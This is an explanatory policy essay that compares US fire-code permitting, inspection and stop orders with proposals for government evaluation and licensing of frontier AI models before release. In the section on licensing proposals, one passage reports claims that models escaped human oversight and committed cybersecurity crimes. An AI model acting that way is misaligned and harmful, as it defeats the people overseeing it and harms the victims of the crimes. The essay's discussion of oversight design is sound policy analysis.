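# Fire codes as a model for inspecting frontier AI before release

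## How fire codes permit, inspect and stop an operation

A fire code is a set of legal rules for preventing fires and explosions and for getting people out safely when a fire starts. It covers buildings and what people do in them, such as welding, dry cleaning, storing petrol and setting off fireworks in front of a crowd. The law requires a permit for the more dangerous of these activities. An official may inspect the place before granting the permit, inspect it again later, and order the activity to stop. The most capable AI models raise the similar question of whether a company should need an official's approval before putting one into use. Fire codes are a working example of such a system, with the detailed legal rules already written.

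The details in this section come from the United States, mostly from Seattle. Seattle prints its fire code with the words it deleted from the national text still visible, so readers can see both the original and the city's changes.

### From a private text to local law

Private organizations, rather than legislatures, write the text of the typical American fire code. The International Code Council (ICC) publishes the International Fire Code, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes a competing text, NFPA 1. Both are model codes, which are complete draft laws that have no legal force until a government adopts them.

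The preface to the City of Seattle's *2021 Seattle Fire Code* (2024) describes how the ICC revises its text every three years. Anyone may propose a change and take part in the debate. Committees then make recommendations. Industry groups, including the American Institute of Architects and the National Association of Home Builders, nominate some committee members, as do the national associations of fire chiefs and state fire marshals. The ICC's governmental members, who are public safety officials with no financial stake in the result, cast the final vote. The ICC has no power to enforce the text.

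A model code gains that power when a government adopts it. The government fills in blanks in the text for the name of the jurisdiction, the class of offence, the fine and the number of days in jail. The City of Fife, in Washington State, adopts the 2021 International Fire Code by reference in a single sentence, along with the state building code council's amendments. Nebraska uses the other model code, NFPA 1, and the Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *Nebraska Amendments to NFPA 1 2012 Edition* contains the state's changes. Governments write narrower private standards into law in the same way. Washington's state fire marshal has adopted the 2011 edition of NFPA 1126, a standard for pyrotechnics close to an audience, through the Washington Administrative Code, the state's collected regulations.

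Cities also edit. In the administrative chapter of the City of Seattle's *2021 Seattle Fire Code*, the drafters several times crossed out "shall" and wrote "may". Under the model text an official must examine the construction documents and must reject a defective application; in Seattle the official may. The same chapter makes enforcement discretionary and puts the duty to comply on owners and occupiers. It classes permits, plan reviews and inspections as "spot checks designed to encourage compliance", with no guarantee that the work behind them meets the code. (Whether such checks prevent fires is an empirical matter that the legal text cannot settle.)

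The fire code official enforces these rules. In Seattle, the fire chief appoints an official to run the department's Fire Prevention Division, who oversees deputies and inspectors. The equivalent term in NFPA 1 is "authority having jurisdiction".

### Getting a permit

Fire codes use two kinds of permit. A construction permit, which Seattle now calls an installation permit, covers installing or altering equipment such as a fuel tank or a spray booth. An operational permit allows the holder to conduct a listed hazardous operation at a named place, either for a set period or until the permit is renewed or revoked.

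Deciding whether an operation needs a permit seldom takes much judgement, because a business can check most of the criteria by simple measurement. Seattle's list has 58 entries, and many set a numerical threshold, such as more than 5 gallons of the most flammable class of liquid indoors, more than 10 pounds of magnesium for melting or grinding, or a place of assembly for 100 people or more. Any amount of highly toxic gas requires a permit, as does nearly any amount of explosives.

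For hot work, such as welding and cutting, the fire official may approve a programme that lets a company's own trained staff issue the individual permits. They may issue them only to the company's employees or for work under its supervision.

The applicant files a form with plans. The official examines them within a reasonable time and, if satisfied that the operation conforms to the code, must issue the permit as soon as practicable. If the official refuses, the applicant can ask for written reasons. Section 105.2.2 allows but does not require the official to inspect the premises, vehicles, containers and devices involved before approving a new operational permit. Under Section 105.3.3, the activity may not begin until the official has issued the permit and carried out the inspections that go with it.

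Officials inspect building work more closely because a finished wall hides what is behind it. The permit holder must tell the official when each stage is ready for inspection, leave the work exposed, and get approval before building further. If somebody covers the work too early, the official can have it uncovered at no cost to the city.

A permit can carry conditions. In Seattle, the official may widen or narrow the permitted activity and may add safety measures beyond those in the code if they are needed for reasonable public safety. The Indiana Fire Prevention and Building Safety Commission's *2026 Indiana Fire Code*, a draft that adapts the 2024 model code, has a section headed "Conditions of a permit," but that section does not explicitly grant this power.

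An operational permit applies only to the current owner or tenant and the current operation, so a change in any of them requires a new permit. The permit stays on the premises, where an inspector can ask to see it. It does not excuse a breach of the code, and an official who approved mistaken plans can still require the applicant to correct them.

The model code provides a conditional permit for sites where one part is ready before the rest. The official lets the applicant use the finished part, under written limits, if it is safe to use before the rest is complete. The holder may do only what the permit covers, does so at their own risk, and has no assurance that the whole site will be approved. Seattle has replaced this permit with a recommendation to the building official, who can grant a temporary certificate of occupancy on much the same terms. The *Fire Code* of Snohomish County, just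 north of Seattle, keeps both names in a section heading.

A conditional permit allows part of an operation to start before the rest is finished, but only if the official already believes that part is safe. This makes it much stricter than a trial run, which lets something doubtful go ahead under observation.

### Inspection after the permit, and the right to refuse it

Owners must keep every required safeguard in working order for as long as they operate, and keep records of tests and servicing for at least three years. The official may make any inspections that seem necessary, and may accept reports from approved agencies or inspections by another jurisdiction. Seattle's administrative chapter contains no general schedule for inspections. Some permits last a year, so their holders return to the department at least annually.

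Under section 104.3, the official may also enter at reasonable times to inspect, after showing credentials and asking permission. If the occupier refuses, the official needs a warrant. That requirement comes from two Supreme Court cases decided in June 1967.

The first case, *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), began in San Francisco, where a tenant turned housing inspectors away from his ground-floor rooms three times because they had no warrant. The city prosecuted him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protected his refusal, but it made the warrant fairly easy to get. Police looking for stolen goods must show probable cause to believe that the goods are in a particular building, whereas a code inspector can get a warrant without suspecting the particular building if reasonable standards for inspecting the area justify a visit. Those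 standards may consider the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood, for example. The Court reasoned that nobody can see faulty wiring from the street and the occupant may not know about it, so requiring specific suspicion would defeat the purpose of inspections. It did not extend the warrant requirement to emergencies.

In the companion case, *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a man who ran a locked commercial warehouse had refused entry to a fire inspector on a routine city-wide canvass. A court convicted him and gave him a suspended fine of $100. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and extended the warrant rule to the parts of business premises that are closed to the public. But the majority added that it did not question "licensing programs which require inspections prior to operating a business or marketing a product". Challenges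 to such programs would be decided case by case, under the general test of reasonableness. So an inspection that comes before a permit is in a different legal position from a surprise visit to somebody who has not applied for one.

Three justices dissented, including Justice Clark, who doubted the majority's expectation that most people would let inspectors in. He cited a voluntary home inspection programme in Portland, Oregon, where occupants refused entry on 2,540 of 16,171 calls, about one in six, and predicted an intolerable burden. But the majority's rule has lasted, and the U.S. Supreme Court later applied it to workplace safety inspections under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970.

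### Correcting a fault and stopping an operation

Many violations can be resolved with a written notice. The model code calls it a notice of violation, and Seattle calls it an order to comply. It describes the fault and normally sets a deadline for fixing it. The recipient has ten days to ask for a review. The city can back the notice with civil penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation, or with a criminal charge that doesn't require proof of intent. For some violations, including overcrowding and failure to follow a permit's conditions, the official can instead issue a citation, with a penalty of $433 for the first and $866 for another within twelve months.

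Halting an activity requires a different power, and the code provides several. Each has its own trigger and covers different things, though people often confuse them. The version adopted by the City of Seattle sets them out as follows.

| Power | What triggers it | What it halts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revocation or suspension of a permit (105.4.1) | Evidence that changed conditions make continued use unsafe or unlawful | The permitted activity, after at least five business days' notice | The official withdraws or modifies the decision, or issues a new permit |
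| Emergency revocation or suspension (105.4.2) | An imminent hazard, where delay may cause imminent harm | The permitted activity, without notice | The official finds the emergency over and reinstates the permit |
| Stop-work order (113) | Work or use that breaks the code, or that is dangerous | The cited work or use, at once | The recipient meets the conditions in the order |
| Stopping an event (109.6) | Overcrowding, a blocked exit route or another life-safety hazard | The event | Someone corrects the condition |
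| Evacuation (114.2) | Hazardous conditions that put occupants in imminent danger | Anyone's presence in the place | The official in charge allows people back |

The model fire code bases revocation of a permit on false statements or misrepresentations in the application, and then lists seven grounds, including use at the wrong place, use for the wrong activity, broken conditions, ignored orders and a permit that the official issued in error. Seattle kept most of that list but replaced the opening test with whether conditions or circumstances have changed so that continued use would be unsafe or would violate the code. A Seattle permit holder who told the truth and kept to every condition can therefore still lose the permit because the surroundings changed.

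A stop-work order halts an activity whether or not anyone holds a permit for it. The official can stop a regulated operation for breaking the code, or for being dangerous even if it breaks no specific rule. The order must be in writing and give the reason and the conditions for starting again, though in an emergency the official may stop the operation first. Seattle calls it a "stop work or use order", and Nebraska's version of NFPA 1 covers "an operation, construction, or use". In the municipal code of Everett, Washington, however, the clause on disobeying such an order mentions only work. A concert is plainly a use of a building, but a venue could argue that it isn't work and that the clause therefore doesn't apply.

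The power to stop an event is narrower and quicker, and some cities have strengthened it. In College Station, Texas, the ordinance *2024 IFC Adoption* lets designated fire or police officers suspend a building's certificate of occupancy for 24 hours for overcrowding or a life-safety violation. The suspension is issued in writing and takes effect immediately.

The fire code official or the fire officer in charge of an incident can order an evacuation. If imminent danger remains and an order with a deadline would be impractical, the city can remove the hazard itself, by demolition if necessary. Only the fire chief or the assistant chief who serves as fire marshal can decide on demolition, and the department must report its use of these powers to the city council every year.

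Appeal procedures vary more than fire officials' powers do. The model code provides a board of appeals, whose members know the subject and do not work for the jurisdiction. An appellant may argue that the official misread the code, that the code does not fully apply, or that an equivalent or better form of construction is available. The board cannot waive a requirement, but the official must act on its decision. Seattle deleted these provisions. An appellant there goes first to the fire code official and then to a Fire Code Appeals Board, whose view is only advisory, before the fire chief makes the final decision.

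The holder of a revoked permit first gets a hearing before the fire code official, the same office that revoked it. After an emergency revocation, the holder has five business days to appeal. The hearing follows within five more business days, and the decision within another five. Recipients of stop-work orders have the least protection, because section 111, on appeals, excludes these orders from the ordinary appeal process and section 113 provides no alternative. A recipient who thinks the order is wrong would presumably have to go to court or meet the conditions for resuming work.

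### What the code did not foresee

A code that listed every permitted material would soon be out of date, so fire codes rely partly on the official's judgment. Section 102.9 of Seattle's code has the fire code official determine any requirement that public safety needs but the code lacks. This power is very broad, and not every code grants it. The Indiana draft has no such clause in its matching section.

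The burden usually falls on whoever wants to do the new thing. Section 104.8.2 lets the official demand a technical opinion and report from a qualified engineer, specialist or laboratory. The owner pays for the expert, but the expert must be acceptable to the official, and the report must analyse the fire safety of the design or operation and recommend any necessary changes. If evidence of compliance is still insufficient, the official may require tests, again at no cost to the city. The tests follow methods in the code or in other recognised standards. Where no accepted method exists, the official approves a procedure, and an approved agency carries it out.

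An applicant can also ask to depart from the prescribed method. The official must approve an alternative material, design or method of construction if it meets the intent of the code and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. An official who refuses must give the reasons in writing. The Indiana Fire Prevention and Building Safety Commission's draft also requires tests of equivalence to be large enough in scale to predict performance in final use. A small sample's resistance to flame in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how a wall will perform. The official can judge equivalence only because the code already prescribes something to compare with, such as an existing kind of fire door when an applicant proposes a new one.

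A listing is a testing laboratory's published finding that a product meets a named safety standard, and it saves the official from assessing every product. Where the Indiana draft requires listed equipment, the listing must rest on the standard that the code specifies, or otherwise on criteria that the official accepts. The installer must follow both the listing and the manufacturer's instructions. Meeting a product standard can also remove the need for a permit. In Seattle, a small, approved gas torch needs no hot work permit if its cylinder complies with a standard from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, and certain other conditions are met.

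A single local official can approve a new wall panel on proof of equivalence, but a few hazards are barred by default. A marked-up draft of Seattle's *Explosives and Fireworks* chapter bars permits for any new explosive material until the federal Department of Transportation has approved it. Laboratories may still obtain permits to use such materials for teaching or research.

### Old buildings and new ones

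Under Section 102.1 of the model fire code, the rules on construction and design apply mainly to structures built after the code is adopted. They apply to an older building only if it was never legal, a separate chapter on existing buildings requires the change, or the official considers it a hazard to life or property. The model code requires that hazard to be "distinct". Seattle changed the word to "imminent", which gives owners of old buildings more protection. The chapter on existing buildings can still require changes, and one of the blanks in the model code is for the date by which certain existing buildings must have sprinklers.

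Section 102.2 applies the rules about operation, maintenance and administration to existing conditions as well as new ones, from the day the code takes effect. The owner of a 1920s theatre may leave its old staircase in place, within limits, but must keep it clear of obstructions. A change of use also ends much of the protection for existing buildings. A building whose use changes, such as a warehouse that becomes a nightclub, must meet the requirements for its new use unless the official approves the change because the new use is less hazardous.

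### A worked example: sparks at a concert

Suppose a music club in Seattle with room for 300 people wants two fountains of sparks at the front of its stage. This example applies real rules to an invented club and incident. A few of the rules come from neighbouring cities, to show what an application involves.

The club's permit as a place of assembly does not cover pyrotechnics, which need a separate operational permit. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Pyrotechnic operator license types*, a display close to an audience requires an operator with a specific state licence, who must follow NFPA 1126. Seattle's draft explosives chapter also requires the person in charge to be at least 21, sober, and able to show knowledge of the safety precautions.

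The club hires a licensed operator and applies for a permit. In Vancouver, Washington, it would fill in the City of Vancouver's *Pyrotechnic Special Effects Permit Application* (2025), which covers any quantity of material. The Everett Municipal Code would require it to have its permit at least thirty days before the show and to include a federal explosives licence or permit in its application. Seattle requires proof of liability insurance, usually $2 million for each occurrence.

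The fire code official reads the plans and is unsure about the fabric panels on the ceiling. The official can require the club to pay for a report from a fire safety specialist and, if doubt remains, can require a test. An inspector then visits the club. Once satisfied, the official issues a permit for two fountains of a named type at marked positions. The permit requires the club to take down the fabric and pay for a fire watch to be on duty during the show. The permit is posted backstage.

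On the night, an inspector comes to watch, which the official may do for any operation under an explosives permit. The inspector finds a third device on the stage that is taller than the other two and not listed on the permit.

The right order depends on conditions in the room. If the third device has not fired and the exits are clear, a stop-work order fits. The pyrotechnics stop, the band can keep playing, and the order sets the conditions for resuming the two approved fountains. The inspector can also have the third device removed and disposed of at the owner's expense. If the club has let in 400 people or pushed equipment into an aisle, the inspector can halt the whole event until somebody fixes the problem. If a curtain is smouldering, the right order is to evacuate, and nobody goes back in until the officer in charge allows it.

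The permit remains in force unless the official acts on it separately. Breaking a permit condition is grounds for revocation. Because the device is gone and the audience has left, the official must give written notice at least five business days before revoking the permit, and hold a hearing if the club asks for one. If there had been an imminent hazard, the official could have suspended the permit immediately and heard the club's appeal afterwards. The club may also receive a citation, which is $433 for a first offense and will probably cost it less than the lost shows.

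### Frontier models and the tests before release

The AI models now in wide use are programs whose behaviour comes from an enormous number of numerical parameters. Training adjusts these parameters automatically, using huge quantities of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A developer may keep the model on computers it controls and sell access, or it may publish the parameters, which lets anyone with suitable hardware copy and run the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters have been published.

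Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before anyone puts it into use. Testers examine its abilities, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and its behaviour, such as whether it deceives users or goes beyond its instructions. They also try to defeat its safeguards by coaxing it into giving help that its developer meant it to refuse. Developers do much of this testing themselves and sometimes give outsiders access. A release permit would make official approval a legal condition of putting the model into use.

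## The case for a release permit for frontier AI

Companies can sell most products without official approval. If a product hurts people, fines, recalls and lawsuits follow. Supporters of a release permit have to show why these remedies would come too late for a frontier model, and why the developer's own tests are not a good enough check before release.

### Why approval would have to come first

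One argument for a release permit is that lawsuits work badly against the kind of harm its supporters fear. Nobody can recall a pathogen, and a court cannot collect more from a company than the company owns. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, asks governments to concentrate on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It chose these because the damage could be severe and hard to reverse, and frontier models could plausibly make it possible soon.

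The model itself may also be impossible to take back. Once people have copied the parameters of an open-weight model, no order to the developer will delete the copies. The argument for approval in advance is weaker for a model that the developer keeps on its own computers and can switch off, but it still applies, because switching the model off won't undo damage already done or recover stolen parameters. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor test in either case. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can arise without the developer expecting or noticing them, so the first sign of one might be the harm it causes.

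Most of the people at risk have no stake in the developer and never agreed to the danger. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and it can distort the decision to release a model. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model three months early, but skipping the last tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the gain. But the developer can lose no more than the $500 billion it has, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion and early release looks profitable. Liability law alone can't correct this, because the developer couldn't pay the other $1.5 trillion.

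Competition widens the gap. Some of that extra $1 billion would come from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, and that part benefits the developer but not society. A developer that waits while its rivals don't will lose those customers, however good its reasons. A rule that binds all of them removes this penalty for caution, at least among the companies it covers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that competitive pressure will grow as AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and argues that no single lab should decide the pace.

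Developers also have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. They choose the tests, run them, decide what result is acceptable and lose money if the result is bad. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that states which abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), objects that developers can revise these commitments whenever they like. Anthropic, which sells its own models, agrees that self-assessment is not enough. Fire codes allow some companies to issue their own hot work permits, but only after the fire official has approved the programme.

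Externalities and competition justify some kind of regulation, though a tax or compulsory insurance might be enough to address them. The case for acting before release depends on harm being irreversible, while developers' conflict of interest is the reason to have an outsider decide. Someone who thinks developers can contain most accidents after release could accept the other reasons and still reject a permit.

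Developers' own support for a permit is weaker evidence than it seems. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to protect its own dominance. The worry has some basis. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's proposal provision by provision in a commentary of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan describes required audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it tries to join the leading companies.

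### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

Anderljung and 23 co-authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. For compliance, they considered voluntary certification, though they thought it would probably fall short. They also considered a supervisor with power to punish developers, and a licence requirement for deploying frontier models or perhaps even developing them. They presented licensing as an option and warned against both overregulation and delay.

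Their draft safety standards already included the graded decision that a permit system needs. Depending on the risk, a developer might release a model freely, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. In 2023 they did not think any model in use had abilities that severely threatened public safety. By September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups were writing to Senate leaders about models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. The groups asked for mandatory, independent examination of models before developers use them internally or release them.

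The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in its *Model Legislation* (2024), with a new federal office, a permit system and emergency powers. The blogger thezvi went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, at first partly by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of computer arithmetic, used to train them. A system trained with fewer than 10²⁴ FLOPs would face no restrictions. A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the parameters and the deployment.

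A deployment permit under this bill would cover one final version of a model and a stated group of users. Three adjudicators, picked at random from a pool that the new office appointed, would decide within 60 days with help from outside technical evaluators. They could attach conditions or ask for revisions, and an applicant who disagreed with the decision could appeal to a board and then to a court.

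The Center's panel would have had more discretion than a fire official, who must approve an operation that conforms to the code. It would have scored each application on factors including the applicant's resources and reputation. thezvi liked much of the bill but disliked this part. A developer could have spent heavily on a model without knowing what score it needed for approval, and officials could have favoured insiders. Open-weight models would also have scored badly on several of the deployment criteria, such as having a plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary. But the bill also required officials to weigh the benefits of open development, and it forbade automatic refusals.

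A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) narrowed its plan, announcing a bill that exempted developers spending less than $1 billion on training. An independent auditor would have to certify a model's safeguards. A federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reached a similar point by smaller steps. Under this plan, which Belfield calls "release gate regulation", companies would first share their safety test results with the government. Independent bodies would later run their own tests, and regulators might eventually use that evidence to decide whether to authorise a release. The plan also includes possible approval of training runs before they start. Belfield compares this approach with those for nuclear power stations, high-risk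 biological experiments and rocket launches.

### Review without a statute

American policymakers have not gone as far as these proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that covers events through June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that matched companies' existing practices became law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the final text cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the order expressly does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

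Actual practice may be stricter. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, though the blueprint names none of the blocked models. If this is right, developers already need the government's consent in effect, without knowing how to get it. That is another argument for a permit, and one that developers would probably find persuasive, because a statute could publish the criteria, set a deadline and let developers appeal a refusal.

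Congress has considered a similar measure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that a draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that negotiations had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

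### ARI's release review, step by step

The August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation lays out the rules for a federal system in general terms. Its companion piece, *The Frontier Scenario*, applies them to a fictional developer called Unicorn AI. Most of the deadlines appear only in the scenario.

Unicorn comes under the law when it plans a training run about four times as large as the legal threshold. ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. No official has to designate Unicorn, because its own engineers and lawyers can work out whether it is covered, as a Seattle shopkeeper can count gallons of flammable liquid. ARI concedes that computation is an imperfect measure of danger, because better algorithms let models trained with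 less computation catch up with those trained with more. The regulator would therefore revise the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a threshold based on what models can do.

Within 60 days, Unicorn files a safety framework. It covers five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber ability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns
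- autonomy, which includes loss of control.

For each area, Unicorn explains how it tests and why those tests are sufficient. It also states at what level of ability it must add safeguards and at what point it must tell the government. The filing names a senior officer responsible for all this. The regulator checks the framework against federal minimum standards, approves it and puts it in a public catalogue, so Unicorn can no longer change its promises quietly.

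A few weeks later, the government and Unicorn begin arranging for a team of ten to twelve federal examiners to work at the company permanently. Unicorn cannot refuse them, whereas a building's occupier can turn away a fire inspector who has no warrant. The examiners read internal test results, reports from staff who have tried to make the model misbehave, and records of who raised which concern with whom. They do not run the company or approve its research. An examiner who has spent two years there will know the company well enough to notice that a test that used to take six weeks now takes two, and will ask why.

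Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes the idea of resident examiners from bank supervision, where Federal Reserve staff continuously monitor the largest banks. Its president, Brad Carson, has also compared AI companies with carmakers and drug companies. Banking is the closer fit for resident examiners because they judge how an organisation behaves over time, while a fire inspector mostly judges the state of a place on the day of a visit.

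Unicorn needs an outside evaluation by a separate team twice, before its own staff start using a new model and again before the public gets it. ARI includes internal use because it sees evidence that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before any customer has access. ARI does not require a license for training, so Unicorn may build any model and faces review only when it wants to use it.

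Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it first uses the model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory come to test it. Each group tests for one area of risk at every covered developer, so it can compare models in a way that no single company can. Unicorn supplies the computing power and access to the model but takes no part in the testing. The specialists work in an environment that the government controls, using their own tools and tests that Unicorn has never seen.

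The team tests the model without its safeguards. A finished product may be trained to refuse to help with a cyberattack, which hides how much help it could give. Safeguards can also fail, and a thief who steals the model's parameters may be able to remove the safeguards. The team has 30 days from when it gets access, and can get more time only by asking in writing and stating a cause. If it finds nothing by the deadline, Unicorn may proceed. ARI argues that without a time limit, a review could hold a model back indefinitely.

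In the story, the government team gets much further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's testers had, and the model crosses a threshold it had fallen just short of in Unicorn's own tests. The results differ because the government team had better tools for elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do.

The examiner in charge sends a findings letter to Unicorn's safety chief, who has seven days to reply. Unicorn believes its existing safeguards are sufficient, but the government team disagrees. Within the seven days, the company submits a plan to improve its elicitation, repeat its own tests and add safeguards for internal use. Meanwhile, its staff may not use the model. Unicorn's own framework requires this halt when a model crosses the threshold, and the regulator only holds the company to it. The exchange takes a few weeks and stays confidential. ARI reserves a separate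 emergency order for severe and imminent dangers that the standards did not foresee. That order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court.

Basing the halt on the developer's own rule narrows the dispute and probably makes it easier to settle, because the two sides have already agreed on the limit and only need to agree on whether the model exceeded it. But a vague or generous framework would leave the examiners with little to enforce, which is why ARI wants federal minimum standards beneath it. ARI invented the result in its story, so the story can't show that government testers would outperform a developer's own staff.

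Afterwards the regulator requires a minimum elicitation method in cyber tests, and every covered developer has 60 days to file a revised framework. The model fire code changes far more slowly, on a three-year cycle. Unicorn also reports each quarter on how far it has automated its own research, and gives faster notice of major changes.

Staffing may be the hardest part. Unicorn is the twelfth company to come under the fictional law. If each of the twelve had a team the size of Unicorn's, the government would need 120 to 144 resident examiners, not counting the specialists who test the models. ARI expects that the government could keep the necessary expertise but probably not the capacity to examine every developer continuously as the number of developers grows. ARI would let accredited private testers share the work if enough competent ones appear.

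### OpenAI's proposal stops short of a permit

OpenAI published its federal proposal on June 2, 2026, the same day as the executive order. It gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's office for testing frontier models. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the law would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would assess a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

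Up to this point the plan resembles the inspection before a fire permit, but it includes no permit. OpenAI would let CAISI recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision. If CAISI misses its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty. A fire inspector with the same powers could warn a club owner that the ceiling fabric will burn, and make the warning public, but could not stop the club from opening.

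OpenAI says it favors this design because it wants many sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper, and because it wants developers to be able to release improved versions step by step without a long wait for each. It also thinks a young institution should take on duties only as fast as it gains the people and money to perform them.

The proposal does put some pressure on developers. A company that ignored a serious finding could be hurt by bad publicity and would remain liable for severe harm. Federal agencies would also have to avoid frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which matters to any developer that wants government contracts. But as written, that rule requires only that the model was evaluated, not that it did well.

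Khan argues that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with them, since they are free to release if it doesn't finish on time. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do that quickly, while the federal tests may take years to develop, and that neither would protect the public in the meantime. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and thinks that, with so few, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

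Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, lies between a permit and a recommendation. It would have developers commission independent evaluations, and it offers lawmakers a range of options for enforcement. Under the main option, a developer that met the requirements would not need approval before release, but an agency could act against one that skipped the evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies include a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the fault.

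### Fire-code steps and their AI counterparts

The table pairs steps in the fire code with their nearest equivalents for AI. The pairings are an analogy, since ARI modeled its plan on bank supervision. The last column names who proposes each AI step, and "analogy only" marks a step that comes from fire practice and is in none of the plans described above.

| Fire code | Nearest AI counterpart | Who proposes the AI step |
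|---|---|---|
| A measured quantity makes a permit necessary, such as more than 5 gallons of flammable liquid | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with $100 million spent on training in a year | ARI |
| The applicant files a form with plans | The developer files a safety framework covering five areas of risk | ARI |
| The official may inspect before approving | Government specialists test the model for 30 days without its safeguards | ARI; OpenAI proposes a test that includes the safeguards |
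| The activity may not begin until the official issues the permit | A federal office issues a deployment permit | Center for AI Policy |
| The official adds conditions to the permit | The office demands further safeguards before it issues the permit | Center for AI Policy |
| The owner pays for a report from an expert the official accepts | The developer engages a qualified independent evaluator | Anthropic |
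| A conditional permit opens the finished part of a site | The developer offers functions that have passed while others await testing | Analogy only |
| The permit stays on the premises for inspectors to see | The developer shows users which version has approval, and for what | Analogy only |
| Inspectors return after the permit | Examiners work inside the company permanently | ARI, following bank supervision |
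| A notice of violation sets a deadline for repairs | A findings letter gives the developer seven days to reply | ARI |
| The official stops a dangerous operation at once | An emergency order halts development or use | ARI |
| Many construction rules spare existing buildings | Existing AI systems are exempt | Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, as thezvi reads it |

The plans differ in what happens when the official doesn't respond. A fire permit requires explicit approval, as does the Center for AI Policy's deployment permit. Under ARI's plan, a model is approved by default after 30 days unless the testers have obtained an extension. That makes ARI's review closer to a right to object than to a release permit, although the regulator must still approve the safety framework. The deadline protects developers from delays, but it exposes the public to more risk if the office is understaffed, because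 a team too busy to test a model properly is likely to find nothing wrong with it.

A fire official also holds every club in the city to the same code, whereas Unicorn's examiners hold Unicorn to a federal minimum and, beyond that, to a document it wrote itself. Fire codes come closest to this in their rule on alternative methods, but there the official can compare the alternative with a prescribed design. An AI regulator would have to write the minimum standards first, and Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself.

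## The case for relying on private testers and insurers

Private laboratories and associations wrote most of the technical standards that fire officials used. Fire insurers funded much of the early work because they had to cover the losses from fires. Some writers on AI think this private role is the part of fire safety most worth copying. They expect private testers to hire scarce experts and update their methods faster than a government office could. The government would license the testers or require developers to carry insurance.

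### How insurers came to test and inspect

At the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, an engineer named William Henry Merrill examined the electrical safety of the Palace of Electricity, as Electronic Design recounts. He then opened a small laboratory in the city with $350 of equipment, and UL's *129 Years* dates his first test report to March 24, 1894. Electricity was a dangerous new technology, and fire insurers backed the laboratory because they needed honest assessments of it. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. (An underwriter decides which risks an insurer will accept and at what price.)

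UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. After a deadly fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, Merrill was apparently struck by how easily companies could sell bogus fire protection products, and in 1906 UL began labelling products that passed its tests. By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried its label, according to UL. An introduction to Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) points out that a labelled device has met fire safety standards but may still not work properly.

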